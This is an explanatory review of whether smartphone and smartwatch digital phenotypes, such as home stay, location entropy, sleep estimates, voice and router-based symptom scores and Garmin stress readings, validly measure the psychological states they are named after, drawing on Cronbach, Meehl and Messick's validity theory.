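# Construct validity of digital phenotypes: do algorithmic outputs measure clinically meaningful states?

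## What is a digital phenotype, and what would make it valid?

A digital phenotype is a description of a person's behaviour or physiology that software computes from the data phones, watches and other personal devices record in daily life. Biologists use the word "phenotype" for the observable traits of an organism, as opposed to its genes. The traits in a digital phenotype are ones a device can detect, such as how far someone travels in a day, when they put the phone down at night and how often they call other people. Most of the research concerns mental health, where researchers hope to recognise depression, mania or an approaching psychotic relapse from changes in ordinary behaviour.

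The term is about ten years old. Galatzer-Levy and Onnela (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Digital Measurement of Psychological Health*, credit it to Jukka-Pekka Onnela, a biostatistician at Harvard. He and three co-authors introduced it in *New Tools for New Research in Psychiatry* (Torous, Kiang and colleagues, 2016) as the "moment-by-moment quantification of the individual-level human phenotype" in its natural setting. Other names were already in use. Mohr, Zhang and Schueller (2017), in *Personal Sensing*, list "reality mining" and "personal informatics" among them, but prefer "personal sensing" because it conveys how intimate the information is.

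Torous and colleagues built a research app, Beiwe, that collects two kinds of raw data for digital phenotyping. Participants supply active data by answering surveys or recording voice samples. The phone logs passive data automatically, including GPS location, acceleration along three axes, the times and lengths of calls and texts (but not their content), nearby Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices, and every time the screen turns on or off. The app collects about a million observations per participant per day. Psychologists had long sampled daily life through ecological momentary assessment (EMA), in which people answer short questions about their current experience several times a day. Unlike EMA, passive sensing doesn't depend on what people report.

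The typical study is small. Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, reviewed 65 studies that relied on a phone's own sensors and found a median of 52 participants and eight weeks of data. Researchers train or test the digital measure against a reference measure, which can be a questionnaire, an interview or a diagnosis. The reference measure was a clinical scale in 41 of the 65 studies, such as the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. Only nine studies used a diagnosis that a clinician had confirmed.

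### Why psychiatry wanted it

Psychiatrists have no blood test for depression. Huckvale, Venkatesh and Christensen (2019) write in *Toward clinical digital phenotyping* that the field has relied almost exclusively on what patients report, has few biological markers, and uses diagnostic categories that remain unclear. Patients completing the PHQ-9 must summarize two weeks from memory, and Adler, Yang and colleagues (2024) cite evidence in *Beyond Detection* that some answer based on their most recent days or a brief period when they felt worst. Paper diaries were meant to reduce this reliance on memory, but participants often filled in missed entries later.

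Another problem is the long gap between appointments. Torous and colleagues note that up to 40 percent of patients who leave hospital on an antipsychotic drug may relapse within a year. The warning signs tend to appear outside the clinic, so people often notice them only once the patient is psychotic again.

Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, made the best-known case for digital phenotyping in *Digital Phenotyping* (2017). He described clinicians who had less than 15 minutes per patient, and said few of them measured mood or behaviour with any standard tool. He cited a study in which 14 practitioners, using clinical judgement alone, noticed deterioration in only 21.4 percent of 70 patients whose symptoms had worsened. This finding supports regular measurement but not the use of phones in particular, since a questionnaire in the waiting room might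 have caught many of the same patients. Insel argued that people with serious mental illness often do not take their medication and may not keep filling in forms either. He was by then working for Mindstrong Health, a company developing phone-based measurement, and disclosed a financial interest in it.

### From a signal to a decision

Mohr and colleagues describe a series of layers from sensor to diagnosis: raw data, features (numbers computed from the raw data), behavioural markers and clinical states. If we add the clinician's response as a final layer, there are four separate inferences, one between each layer and the next.

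1. Signal to feature: the phone records its position, and software works out how many hours a day its owner spends at home.
2. Feature to behaviour: many hours at home stand for social withdrawal.
3. Behaviour to symptom or state: social withdrawal stands for depression.
4. State to clinical decision: the score points to depression, so a nurse from the clinic calls the patient.

Any of these four links can fail while the other three hold. Suppose a man leaves his phone on the kitchen table and spends the day out with friends. The software reports that he was at home all day, so the first link fails, whether or not staying in is related to depression. Less obvious errors also affect this link. A satellite fix is usually accurate to within 30 to 50 feet, which may not be enough to distinguish a person's flat from the neighbour's. The phone's operating system also sometimes withholds a reading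 to save the battery, so the software has to fill gaps.

The second link fails when an accurate count of hours at home is wrongly labelled as social withdrawal. Someone who works from home and has friends round in the evening has not withdrawn. Call logs can be misread in the same way. Mohr and colleagues point out that people rarely speak to some of those closest to them, and that much contact happens face to face or through other apps.

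A patient who really has withdrawn may be depressed, but reduced social activity is also common in schizophrenia, and people avoid company out of anxiety. A depressed person may also keep a full social calendar, so frequent contact with others doesn't rule out depression. None of the nine items on the PHQ-9 covers seeing other people.

Even a correct reading of depression may not improve the patient's care. The patient may already have a therapist who knows about the depression, or the clinic may have nothing to offer. Insel called getting from better data to better care the "last mile" and conceded that no study had yet shown that digital phenotyping could do this. Adler and colleagues consulted 41 mental health clinicians, who saw uses for passive data in treating particular patients but needed more context before they could interpret a signal or act on it.

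Most studies correlate a feature with a questionnaire score, which tests the first three links together rather than one at a time. If each of the three has a correlation of 0.7, and the stages are connected only through the steps between them, computed hours at home will correlate with depression at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. That weak result does not reveal which link lost the most. Even a strong correlation would not establish that all three links held, because losing a job can both keep a person at home and lower their mood without any social withdrawal. Huckvale and colleagues therefore want researchers to spend more effort on intermediate behaviours and functions, where a reference measure is closer to what the sensor records and errors are easier to find. Some machine-learning methods instead map raw data directly onto a diagnosis, which may improve prediction but leaves no intermediate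 links to inspect.

### What psychologists mean by validity

Psychologists were asking whether a number measures what it is supposed to measure long before smartphones existed. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what a publisher should have to show before releasing a psychological test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), wrote the classic account of the committee's main innovation, the concept of construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

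Validation until then had mostly meant correlating a test with a criterion, an outcome that the tester wanted to predict. That is enough for some purposes. An employer who uses a block-building test to pick workers only needs to know whether the scores predict job performance. But anxiety and intelligence have no outcome that everyone accepts as the thing itself. Like depression and stress, they are constructs, which are attributes that researchers postulate and infer from indicators because nobody can observe them directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the named construct.

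Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct nobody can observe gets its meaning from its lawful relations to other things, which together they called a nomological network. These laws can connect constructs with each other, constructs with observable behaviour, or observables with each other. The laws may be statistical, but a construct is scientifically admissible only if at least some of them involve observables. A rough network for depression would hold that it disturbs sleep, dulls pleasure, often follows loss, and lifts with effective treatment over weeks rather than minutes. A score that measures depression should show these same relations.

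They illustrated the procedure with an invented test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show how well X predicts sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant, such as that it measures academic ambition. The researcher therefore looks for more evidence and finds that X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and that patients with anxiety states score higher on it than patients with depression. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, whereas a measure of ambition should correlate with both.

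The example contains the two main kinds of evidence in this field. Convergent evidence shows that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, as X does with the anxiety scale. Discriminant evidence shows that it agrees less with measures of different constructs. A phone-based depression score needs both. If it correlates with the PHQ-9 but correlates just as strongly with a fatigue questionnaire or a count of hours worked, it could equally be a measure of fatigue or workload. Psychologists later developed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to show both kinds of evidence together.

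Cronbach and Meehl thought that a single coefficient for validity would rarely be available, but that a researcher could often set upper and lower bounds. The bounds come from squaring a correlation, which gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and the theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge. Then at least 16 percent of the test's reliable variation (0.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity, so at most 84 percent can reflect it. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, 36 percent is a tentative lower bound. Only further studies can narrow this wide range. A withdrawal score that correlated 0.40 with working from home would have the same upper bound, provided that working from home really is unrelated to withdrawal.

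When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the design of the study, and the data alone cannot show which. This matters for digital measures because their advocates sometimes hope that sensors will prove better than the questionnaires against which they are now judged. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that a new measure can surpass the one first used to validate it, as the thermometer did. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted the first thermometers because the readings agreed with touch. The thermometer later displaced touch because observers using it agreed with one another, because it revealed regular patterns in melting points and gas pressures, and because physicists found a theory that explained why mercury expands. A phone score could in principle overtake the PHQ-9 in the same way, but it would have to reveal clearer patterns in the facts about depression,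 such as who relapses and who responds to which drug. Disagreement with the questionnaire is not enough to show that the score is better. Cronbach and Meehl warned that "This way lies delusion" for test developers who blame the theory whenever it conflicts with their test and do no further research.

The rest of psychology has mostly not followed this programme either. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have done what Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Computer scientists often call the questionnaire in their studies the "ground truth", but in Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 account no criterion is automatically treated as the truth, and its validity is also under investigation.

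### Validating a use, not a device

"One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," Cronbach and Meehl wrote. Forty years later Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, built a general theory around that thought. Textbooks had come to treat content, criterion and construct validity as alternatives from which a test developer could choose. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, merged them into one judgement about how well evidence and theory support both the meaning that people give to a score and the actions they base on it. He distinguished six aspects of this judgement:

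- content: whether the measure covers the relevant ground
- substantive: whether the processes that theory names actually produce the scores
- structural: whether the parts of the score fit together as the parts of the construct do
- generalizability: whether the meaning holds across people and settings
- external: how the score relates to other measures
- consequential: what follows from using it

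The last of these remains contentious, since some theorists would separate a test's effects from the question of what it measures. Messick counted harm against validity only when it comes from a defect in the measurement, for instance when a clinic keeps phoning healthy people who work from home. If an insurer raised premiums based on an accurate depression score, that would be a problem of social policy.

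A watch therefore cannot be called valid or invalid in general. The same hours-at-home figure might support the inference that a patient's routine has changed since last month but not that the patient is depressed, and an inference that holds for office workers might not hold for pensioners. The figure itself may also change, because a company that sells only a finished score can alter the formula without telling anyone. This is one reason Torous and colleagues insist on raw data. Regulators apply a similar principle when they ask for a context of use, a statement of who is measured, with what device and for which decision.

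Messick also named the two basic ways a score can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the measure leaves out part of the construct. Hours at home, used as a measure of social withdrawal, will miss someone who goes to a busy office every day and speaks to nobody. A depression score built from location data captures guilt or suicidal thoughts only as far as they affect movement. In construct-irrelevant variance, the measure also reflects something other than the construct. Remote work, a broken leg, a new baby and a week of rain all add hours at home.

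Messick held that both threats are present in every assessment and that the second can affect some groups more than others. His example was a test of subject knowledge written in difficult prose, which gives poor readers scores that understate what they know. Similarly, a withdrawal score based on time at home would be too high for people who care for a relative or use a wheelchair in a town with few ramps. But what counts as irrelevant depends on the score's label. If the score is labelled "time spent at home", the broken leg does not contaminate it. Part of the trouble with digital phenotypes is that simple features are given ambitious names, and the more ambitious the name, the more of the feature's variation counts as error.

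### Reliable, accurate, valid

Papers on digital phenotyping often report evidence of reliability or predictive accuracy in a way that makes it easy to mistake for evidence of construct validity.

A measure is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result. In the 1970s, Robert Spitzer and colleagues tried to make psychiatric diagnosis reliable by replacing loose descriptions with checklists that different clinicians could apply in the same way, on the theory that reliable diagnoses would lead to valid ones. Galatzer-Levy and Onnela judge that the theory failed. The new categories overlapped heavily, were a poor guide to treatment, and did not correspond to distinct genetic or brain mechanisms. If a state ought to change, a stable score can even be evidence against the measure. For example, a stress score that is the same before an exam and on holiday is probably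 not measuring stress.

Predictive accuracy is the degree to which a model's output matches an outcome or reference measure in data not used to build the model. The employer's block test is predictively accurate if people who score well also work well, even if nobody knows what the test measures. Not knowing doesn't matter as long as conditions stay the same. But when a clinic applies a model to different people, the unknown reason for its success may no longer hold. Adler and colleagues find signs that models detecting depression lose accuracy in more varied samples.

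Construct validity draws on a wider range of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale from a widely used personality inventory, developed on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored high on it, as did professional actors and the high-school pupils whom classmates thought least responsible. No single criterion covers these groups, yet clinicians who knew the scale would have guessed every result from a rough idea of the disposition behind it. Confirming such varied predictions supports an interpretation far better than repeatedly confirming predictions of the same kind. By that standard, a digital depression score that has been compared only with symptom questionnaires has little evidence of construct validity, however many studies have made the comparison.

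Correlations in this field can be between-person or within-person. A between-person association relates people's averages, such as whether people who spend more time at home are more depressed. A within-person association relates changes in the same person over time, such as whether someone is more depressed in the weeks they spend more time at home. Either can exist without the other. For example, if a sample includes contented pensioners who spend nearly all day indoors, average time at home may be unrelated to depression across the sample, even though each pensioner's mood tends to be lower during an unusual run of days inside. Screening a population for undiagnosed depression relies on between-person associations, while watching a known patient for relapse relies on within-person ones. A study that compares each participant's average location data with a single questionnaire score can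 therefore support only screening, however many observations it collects per person.

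## Do the computed features measure the behaviours they are named after?

A phone's location record is a long list of coordinates and times. Software has to infer where the owner lives before it can count the hours they spend there. Saeb, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior*, published a recipe for this that researchers still use. They recruited 40 adults through the advertising site Craigslist and had them carry a phone for two weeks while an app recorded its position every five minutes. The analysis had four steps:

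1. Estimate the speed at each reading, and set aside readings faster than 1 km/h as travel.
2. Group the remaining readings into places with K-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters and keeps each point as close as possible to its cluster's centre. Start with one cluster and add more until no point lies over 500 metres from its centre.
3. Take as home the cluster where the phone spent the most time between midnight and 6 a.m., provided it is also one of the three most visited places overall.
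4. Divide the time at home by the time in all the clusters to get "home stay".

The same readings yield two other common features. Location variance describes how far apart a person's stops lie:

location variance = log(variance of latitude + variance of longitude)

Entropy describes how evenly a person divides their time among places, where pᵢ is the share of time in place i:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

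A woman who spends 16 hours of a day at home, six at the office and two at a gym, ignoring travel, has time shares of 0.667, 0.25 and 0.083. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.270, 0.347 and 0.207, which add up to an entropy of 0.824. Saeb and colleagues also divide entropy by its highest possible value, the logarithm of the number of places, to get a normalized entropy between 0 and 1. Hers is 0.824/1.099, or 0.75. A coworker who spends 16 hours at home and eight at the office has a lower entropy, 0.637, but a higher normalized entropy, 0.92. The researcher's choice between the two versions of the feature therefore determines whose day counts as more varied.

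Entropy also doesn't depend on what the places are. Twelve hours at home and twelve in a hospital bed give an entropy of 0.693, the maximum for two places. The name is also easy to misread. A systematic review, *Digital health tools for the passive monitoring of depression*, describes high entropy as "spending more time in fewer, more consistent locations", but the formula above gives that pattern low entropy.

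Location variance depends heavily on distance. If two people keep the same hours but one works ten kilometres from home and the other one kilometre, the first has a hundred times the variance before the logarithm is taken, though neither is more active or sociable. The formula also uses degrees, and a degree of longitude covers less ground towards the poles. A kilometre travelled east in Oslo spans about twice as many degrees as it would at the equator, so a study that pools several countries would have to convert to metres first.

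Home stay looks like the safest of these features, but its accuracy depends on the rule for finding home. The rule would place a night-shift nurse's home at the hospital. Saeb and colleagues had no night workers in their sample, and the rule picked out exactly one home for every participant, though that doesn't establish that it was the right building. With a 500-metre limit, a trip to the corner shop or an evening with a neighbour can also count as time at home. Hackett, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mobility-Based Smartphone Digital Phenotypes for Unobtrusively Capturing Everyday Cognition*, used a 200-metre limit, which encloses less than a sixth of the area, and looked for home between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. The same person could get quite different figures for time at home from the two teams.

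Hackett and colleagues also did more than most to check what their features measure. They compared four weeks of location data from 34 older adults with questionnaires about how far the participants had ventured from home and how much they took part in community life. People who moved around more, and among more places, tended to report a wider range and more participation, with correlations of 0.3 or more. This convergent evidence is fairly weak. Because the sample was small, the researchers treated any correlation above 0.3 as meaningful, whether or not it was statistically significant. In addition, the questionnaire about range covered the month before the phones started recording. A diary of where each person went during the same four weeks would have tested the features more directly.

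They found that participants with less regular movement had better thinking and mood. They had expected the opposite, because people in cognitive decline become less consistent from day to day. Most participants were retired, and a retired person with an unpredictable week may have a lot to do. The features were also related to income, season and whether someone had a job, so a low mobility score could partly reflect winter or a low income.

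### Sleep

Sleep has a better reference measure than social life does. Polysomnography uses electrodes to record brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity through the night. A phone detects none of these. *Tracking Subjective Sleep Quality and Mood With Mobile Sensing* (Niemeijer, Mestdagh and Kuppens, 2022) compared six rules for inferring sleep, each based on a different kind of phone signal. Depending on the rule, the owner counts as asleep when the phone is charging, connected to Wi-Fi, lying still or in the dark, when its screen is off, or when its accelerometer reads close to zero. The software divides the hours from 10 p.m. to 10 a.m. into five-minute windows and takes the start of the first run of three to five "asleep" windows as bedtime.

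Bedtimes estimated from the light sensor were almost all exactly 10 p.m., the earliest time the software could assign. The participants were mostly students with an average age of 22, so this was probably not when they fell asleep. The sensor also registers darkness when a phone is face down or in a pocket. Charging was a better signal, but the researchers had asked everyone to charge their phone overnight, and it might work less well without that instruction.

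Niemeijer and colleagues also collect results from earlier validation studies. One app that combined light, sound, movement and phone use estimated sleep duration with an error of about 42 minutes, compared with 23 minutes for a method that needed the phone on the bed and 10 minutes for wearable devices. Another study compared a phone app with polysomnography. The app distinguished sleep from waking with 85.9 percent accuracy, but its sleep measures did not correlate significantly with those from polysomnography.

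These two results are compatible because people are asleep for most of the time they spend in bed. If someone sleeps for seven of eight hours in bed, an app that labels the whole night as sleep will be right 87.5 percent of the time. It will also give the same result for a good sleeper as for someone who lay awake from three until four. Studies that classify short periods as sleep or waking have a similar problem. In one, classifications based on phone data were correct for 88.8 percent of ten-minute periods, but those based on the time of day alone were correct for 86.9 percent, so the sensors added less than two percentage points.

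A watch avoids the problem of a phone left in another room, but one that relies on movement still infers sleep from stillness, and may count someone who lies awake without moving as asleep. Some phone studies use a wristband as their reference, so their results show agreement between two estimates. The StudentLife app, for example, estimated 95 percent of bedtimes to within 25 minutes of those from a Jawbone wristband. This evidence reasonably supports phone-based estimates of when people go to bed and get up, but gives much less support to estimates of wakefulness during the night, which is what a clinician treating insomnia most needs to know.

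### Sociability

Sensor-based measures of social life are indirect, because they rely on call and text logs, Bluetooth signals, or speech picked up by the microphone. Bluetooth registers a stranger on the train and misses a friend whose phone is switched off. A speech detector may respond to a television. Researchers also disagree about whether high or low values of some features indicate a problem. Davidson (2022), in *The Crossroads of Digital Phenotyping*, mentions a sudden drop in phone use as a possible sign of social withdrawal, whereas Saeb and colleagues examined heavy phone use as a possible sign of depression.

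*Capturing the Dynamics of the Social Environment Through Experience Sampling Methods* (Langener, Stulp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 275 studies that tracked people's social lives, most of them with EMA. Excluding studies that sampled audio, twelve relied on passive sensing alone. Six of those twelve offered no evidence that their measures were related to social life. One of the six treated location and movement data as indicators of social interaction, and another used the number of contacts as the size of a person's social network.

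Even the six studies that Langener and colleagues credit with some validation did not always check the behaviour itself. In one, scores from a model built on movement, calls and texts correlated 0.7 with a social anxiety questionnaire. That is a strong result for predicting social anxiety, but it doesn't show how well the calls and texts measured social contact.

The closest thing to direct observation is the electronically activated recorder, a device that saves short snippets of sound through the day for researchers to code by ear. In one study in the review, the coders' judgement of when people were interacting correlated only 0.39 with participants' own reports, and agreement about how deep the conversations were was lower, at 0.31. The recordings may not be the problem, because people forget brief exchanges and may differ on whether sitting silently beside a partner counts as company.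 But if human listeners and participants agree this loosely about when people were socializing, there is no firm standard against which to check a Bluetooth count. Automating the coding adds another assumption. One study took speech to be present whenever Google's transcription software produced any text, and nobody checked the recordings.

The most worrying result in the review is that distance travelled correlated 0.6 with the number of social interactions healthy people reported, but only 0.07 among people with schizophrenia. Distance was therefore almost useless as a measure of social contact in the schizophrenia group. Speech picked up by the microphone did better in that group, with correlations of about 0.5. A researcher who validated distance on healthy volunteers and then used it in a psychiatric clinic would have chosen the wrong sensor. Langener and colleagues caution that results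 vary a great deal between studies, so the exact figures may not hold up, but they are a good reason to repeat the validation in the group the measure is meant for.

### The same behaviour on different phones

Two phones in the same pocket can produce different records. Langener, Siepe and colleagues (2024) give several reasons in *A template and tutorial for preregistering studies using passive smartphone measures*. Google's location service combines satellite signals with nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts, so researchers who export its data may not know how it determined a given position. Positions from masts are less precise in the countryside. The operating system may take fewer readings than the researcher requested, and some research apps run only on Android. Davidson adds that differences between devices are not always easy to explain.

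These differences can change a study's findings. One systematic review, *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment*, notes a study in which results for location variance were inconsistent between types of smartphone. Another, *A Systematic Review of Location Data for Depression Prediction*, describes a comparison in which satellite and Wi-Fi positions combined correlated more strongly with depression than satellite positions alone, although both recorded the same behaviour.

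If the errors were random, they would mostly weaken correlations. They are a bigger problem when the type of phone is correlated with something else about its owner. Where richer people tend to buy iPhones, a difference between iPhone and Android readings will look like a difference between rich and poor people's habits. The simplest check is to have some participants carry both kinds of phone for a week and compare the features.

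### The analyst's choices

Researchers also have to choose how much time each feature covers. A day is a common choice, and *Framework for Ranking Machine Learning Predictions* describes an entropy feature based on the places a person visits during a day. Saeb and colleagues instead used the whole two weeks. A man who alternates whole days between his own flat and his girlfriend's has an entropy of zero every day, the lowest possible value, but 0.693 over the two weeks, the highest possible for two places.

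Summary statistics can hide just as much. *The Association Between Home Stay and Symptom Severity in Major Depressive Disorder* relates depression to each person's median daily time at home over two weeks. Suppose a patient is at home for 12 hours a day on eight days and doesn't leave the house at all on the other six. The median is 12 hours, the same as for someone who is at home for 12 hours every day, while the mean is just over 17. Using the median is a sensible way to limit the effect of faulty readings, but here it also hides the six days that matter most.

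*It's All About Timing* tests how the choice of time window affects results, using data from ten students whose phones recorded their behaviour for 28 days while they answered questions about their mood several times a day. Different windows led to different conclusions about how behaviour and mood were related. The sample is too small to establish which window is best, but it does show that the choice matters, and researchers rarely justify it.

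Niemeijer and colleagues went further with a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every sensible combination of choices and report all the results. They varied the sensor and its threshold, the sleep feature, the rule for bedtime, the treatment of outliers and the statistical model. The outcomes were how well people said they had slept, their negative mood, and depression. They ran 12,600 combinations on data from 50 people. The choices altered the features themselves. For instance, a stricter movement threshold produced later bedtimes and longer interruptions from the same nights.

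Most of the models did no better than guessing the average on data held back for validation. One model accounted for 56 percent of the variation in sleep ratings in the data used to build it and 53 percent in the validation data, but did much worse than guessing the average on a further set of data from the same participants. With thousands of combinations to choose from, some will pass one check by luck. The best models for sleep ratings still accounted for up to 35 percent of the variation in the final test, so their accuracy was not all due to chance. But if a paper reported only one successful combination, readers could not tell whether it would hold up on further data or had passed by luck.

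The preregistration template from Langener and colleagues (2024) is one remedy. Before the analysis, researchers state which features they will compute and what each is supposed to represent, including assumptions that usually go unstated, such as that location data capture social behaviour. This prevents them from choosing the time window that gives the best result, but they still need a theory of how quickly the behaviour changes to know which window is right.

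### When the data go missing

Saeb and colleagues analysed location data from only 18 of their 40 participants because they excluded anyone whose data were missing more than half the time. Some gaps came from faults in an early version of the app, others from phones with no charge or no network. The 12 participants who were in none of the analyses had depression scores similar to the rest, which is reassuring, though only a large difference would show up in such a small group.

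Gaps in the data are fairly harmless if they have nothing to do with the behaviour being measured. A server fault that deletes a random day of data makes an average less precise without biasing it. Gaps can bias the average when their cause is also what the researcher wants to measure. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". For example, someone who is too depressed to get out of bed may also not charge their phone. The missing hours are then hours spent at home, so the remaining data make the person look more active than they were.

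Filling the gaps can make this worse. The software that Hackett and colleagues used fills a gap by resampling the same person's recorded movements. This works well if the missing days resemble the others, but if the phone tends to run out of battery on bad days, the software may fill those gaps with movements from better days. In the sleep study, a window without data took the value of the window before it, so if a phone switched off while its owner seemed to be asleep, the owner would be counted as asleep until the next reading.

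Gaps in the data may be more informative than the data themselves. *Distinguishing Common Digital Phenotyping and Self-Report Parameters for Monitoring and Predicting Depression* (Busshart, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies. In one of them, which had 614 participants, people who engaged less with the study's phone app and wristband were more depressed. The review lists the predictive value of this finding as unclear. If it holds up, excluding people with patchy data would remove some of the most unwell, and filling in their gaps would hide a sign that they are unwell.

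A model can reasonably use the gaps, but a feature called "time at home" should not include them. A score that rises because the phone is off measures something about how a person uses the phone, which could change for reasons unrelated to mood. For example, an operating-system update that restricts background apps might make every patient in a clinic look worse overnight. It would be better to report "hours without data" as a separate feature, record the battery level and app permissions to distinguish a dead phone from a blocked app, and test whether the gaps predict symptoms once those causes are known.

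Following up on missing data also has a drawback. Hackett and colleagues' system emailed staff when a participant's phone sent nothing for more than three days, and someone then got in touch to fix it. That is good practice in a study of movement, but in a study of relapse the phone call would end a gap that might have predicted the relapse, and might also help the patient.

### Symptom names on voices and routers

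Two recent systems map raw features directly to named psychiatric symptoms. Both come from the University of St. Gallen, one jointly with the University of Zurich. They use the definition of depression in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, including either depressed mood or loss of interest.

*IHearYou* (Länzlinger, Müller and colleagues, 2025) analyses speech on a local computer and is designed for use at home. It measures features such as pitch, pauses and loudness, compares them with the speaker's usual values, and adds up the deviations into a score for each symptom. Some of the links between features and symptoms are plausible. Slow speech and long pauses count towards psychomotor slowing, which clinicians listen for. Others are much harder to defend. A lower and breathier voice counts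 towards a change in weight or appetite, and certain properties of the sound spectrum count towards suicidal thoughts.

The symptom scores also share features, which makes it hard for them to measure different things. The scores for sleep problems and fatigue use the same two features, with the same direction and weight, so the system can hardly distinguish the two. Jitter and shimmer, small irregularities in the pitch and loudness of the voice, count towards five symptoms, including both depressed mood and loss of interest. A hoarse throat that made the voice less steady would therefore raise five of the nine scores together, the number the DSM-5 rule requires for a diagnosis. The rule treats each symptom as separate evidence, but these symptoms partly rest on the same evidence. Länzlinger and colleagues regard the overlap as useful redundancy that protects against noise.

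The paper tested whether voice features were associated with two symptoms, psychomotor change and poor concentration, in recordings of 64 people who had also completed the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without its question about self-harm). No association was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The paper still lists three of its four hypotheses as "supported" because the correlations were in the expected direction, which can easily happen by chance in a small sample. The test also compared different speakers, whereas the system is supposed to detect changes in one person's voice.

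A second test used the Toronto Emotional Speech Set, a collection of acted emotional speech. The researchers joined clips into long recordings with slower speech and added pauses, and the score for psychomotor change rose. This confirms that the software responds to slow speech as its designers intended, but it provides no evidence about depression.

*CareNet* (Nef and Rodrigues, 2025) infers symptoms less directly still, from the timing and destinations of traffic through a home's internet router, without reading its content. The score for sleep problems depends mostly on late-night network activity, and the score for poor concentration depends mostly on DNS look-ups, the requests a device makes to find a website's address. It counts bursts of look-ups for different sites as a short attention span and repeated look-ups for the same site as indecision. But phones and televisions also make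 these requests when nobody is using them, and a busy household contains many devices.

In their scoring, Nef and Rodrigues set an upper limit for each feature and ignore values above it as outliers, so 60 bursts of look-ups an hour count as nearly the strongest possible evidence of poor concentration, while 62 count as none. They treat a symptom as present if its score passes a threshold on six of the last 14 days, although the DSM-5 rule this is meant to reproduce requires the symptom "nearly every day".

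CareNet's evaluation used two existing collections of network traffic. In one, a continuous 40-day recording, the system reported persistent problems with sleep and attention. But the data include no information about how anyone slept or concentrated, so the result can't be checked. Nef and Rodrigues describe the output as non-diagnostic, say that guilt and low mood cannot be reliably inferred from network traffic, and acknowledge that the weights still need checking against the PHQ-9 and wrist-worn movement recorders.

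Both teams present their systems as explainable alternatives to opaque machine learning, and anyone can indeed read the rules and find the problems described here. But a visible rule can still be wrong, and a familiar diagnostic label may make a clinician less likely to question it. CareNet's "sleep" measure mostly captures late-night network activity and could accurately be called that. To justify the name "sleep", Nef and Rodrigues could start by asking a few households to keep sleep diaries for a month while the router records.

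## Do sensor scores for stress, tiredness and sleep match what people feel?

Many smartwatches turn the wearer's heartbeat into a score for stress or energy. One way to check these scores is to ask people how they feel while they wear the watch. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, using data from WARN-D, a Dutch project to build an early-warning system for depression in students. Participants wore a Garmin VivoSmart 4 watch for 85 days and answered four short surveys a day on their phones.

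In each survey, participants rated two statements, "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The morning survey also included "Last night, I slept well". The researchers compared the answers with the watch's stress score, its estimate of hours slept, and its "body battery", which Garmin presents as a measure of the body's energy reserves. The stress and body battery scores run from 0 to 100 and update every three minutes, so for the main analysis the researchers averaged them over the half hour around each survey. Excluding people with too little data left 730 participants for stress, 781 for tiredness and 709 for sleep.

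To separate within-person from between-person associations, Siepe and colleagues subtracted each student's average rating from their individual ratings. They then estimated how much the watch's output changed when the rating rose by one point, allowing this change to differ between students. The models for stress and tiredness also adjusted for the time of day. They also reported the effects in standard deviations, which makes the three results easier to compare. Squaring these standardized effects gives a rough estimate of the variance that the ratings and the watch's output share.

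| Self-report | Watch output | Change in output per rating point | Standardised effect | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score | +0.49 points | 0.026 | 0.07% |
| Tiredness | Body battery | −1.55 points | −0.082 | 0.7% |
| Sleep quality | Sleep duration | +20 minutes | 0.26 | 6.8% |

The watch's 100-point stress score was only about three points higher when students gave the highest stress rating than when they gave the lowest. At the same level of reported stress, evening scores were almost 23 points higher than morning scores. The between-person association was also small and not statistically significant, so the score would be little help in finding the students who generally feel most stressed.

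Individual students differed widely from these averages. If individual effects follow the bell curve that the model assumes, the stress score fell as reported stress rose in about 35 percent of students. The equivalent figures are about 17 percent for body battery and 6 percent for sleep. A rough calculation that ignores the direction of each student's association, so that positive and negative ones can't cancel out, still gives an average shared variance of only about 0.6 percent for stress.

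The half-hour window did not explain the weak association either. Siepe and colleagues tried five windows, from 15 minutes to four hours, and placed each before, around and after the survey. Across the 15 combinations, the stress score changed by 0.17 to 0.67 per rating point. Using the highest readings in each window instead of the mean made the association only slightly stronger. For tiredness, long windows before the survey tended to work best, which makes sense if people grow tired gradually.

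The study found a weak average association between stress readings and reported stress. The association varied between people, and in some students the two measures rose together. Some press reports wrongly said that no participant's stress readings matched their feelings. The University of Marburg's *New publication about EMA* more accurately describes the results for stress and fatigue as weak correlations. Gizmodo's *New study finds smartwatches aren't that good at measuring stress* quotes an interview in which Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, called the correlation for stress "basically zero", a fair description of the average.

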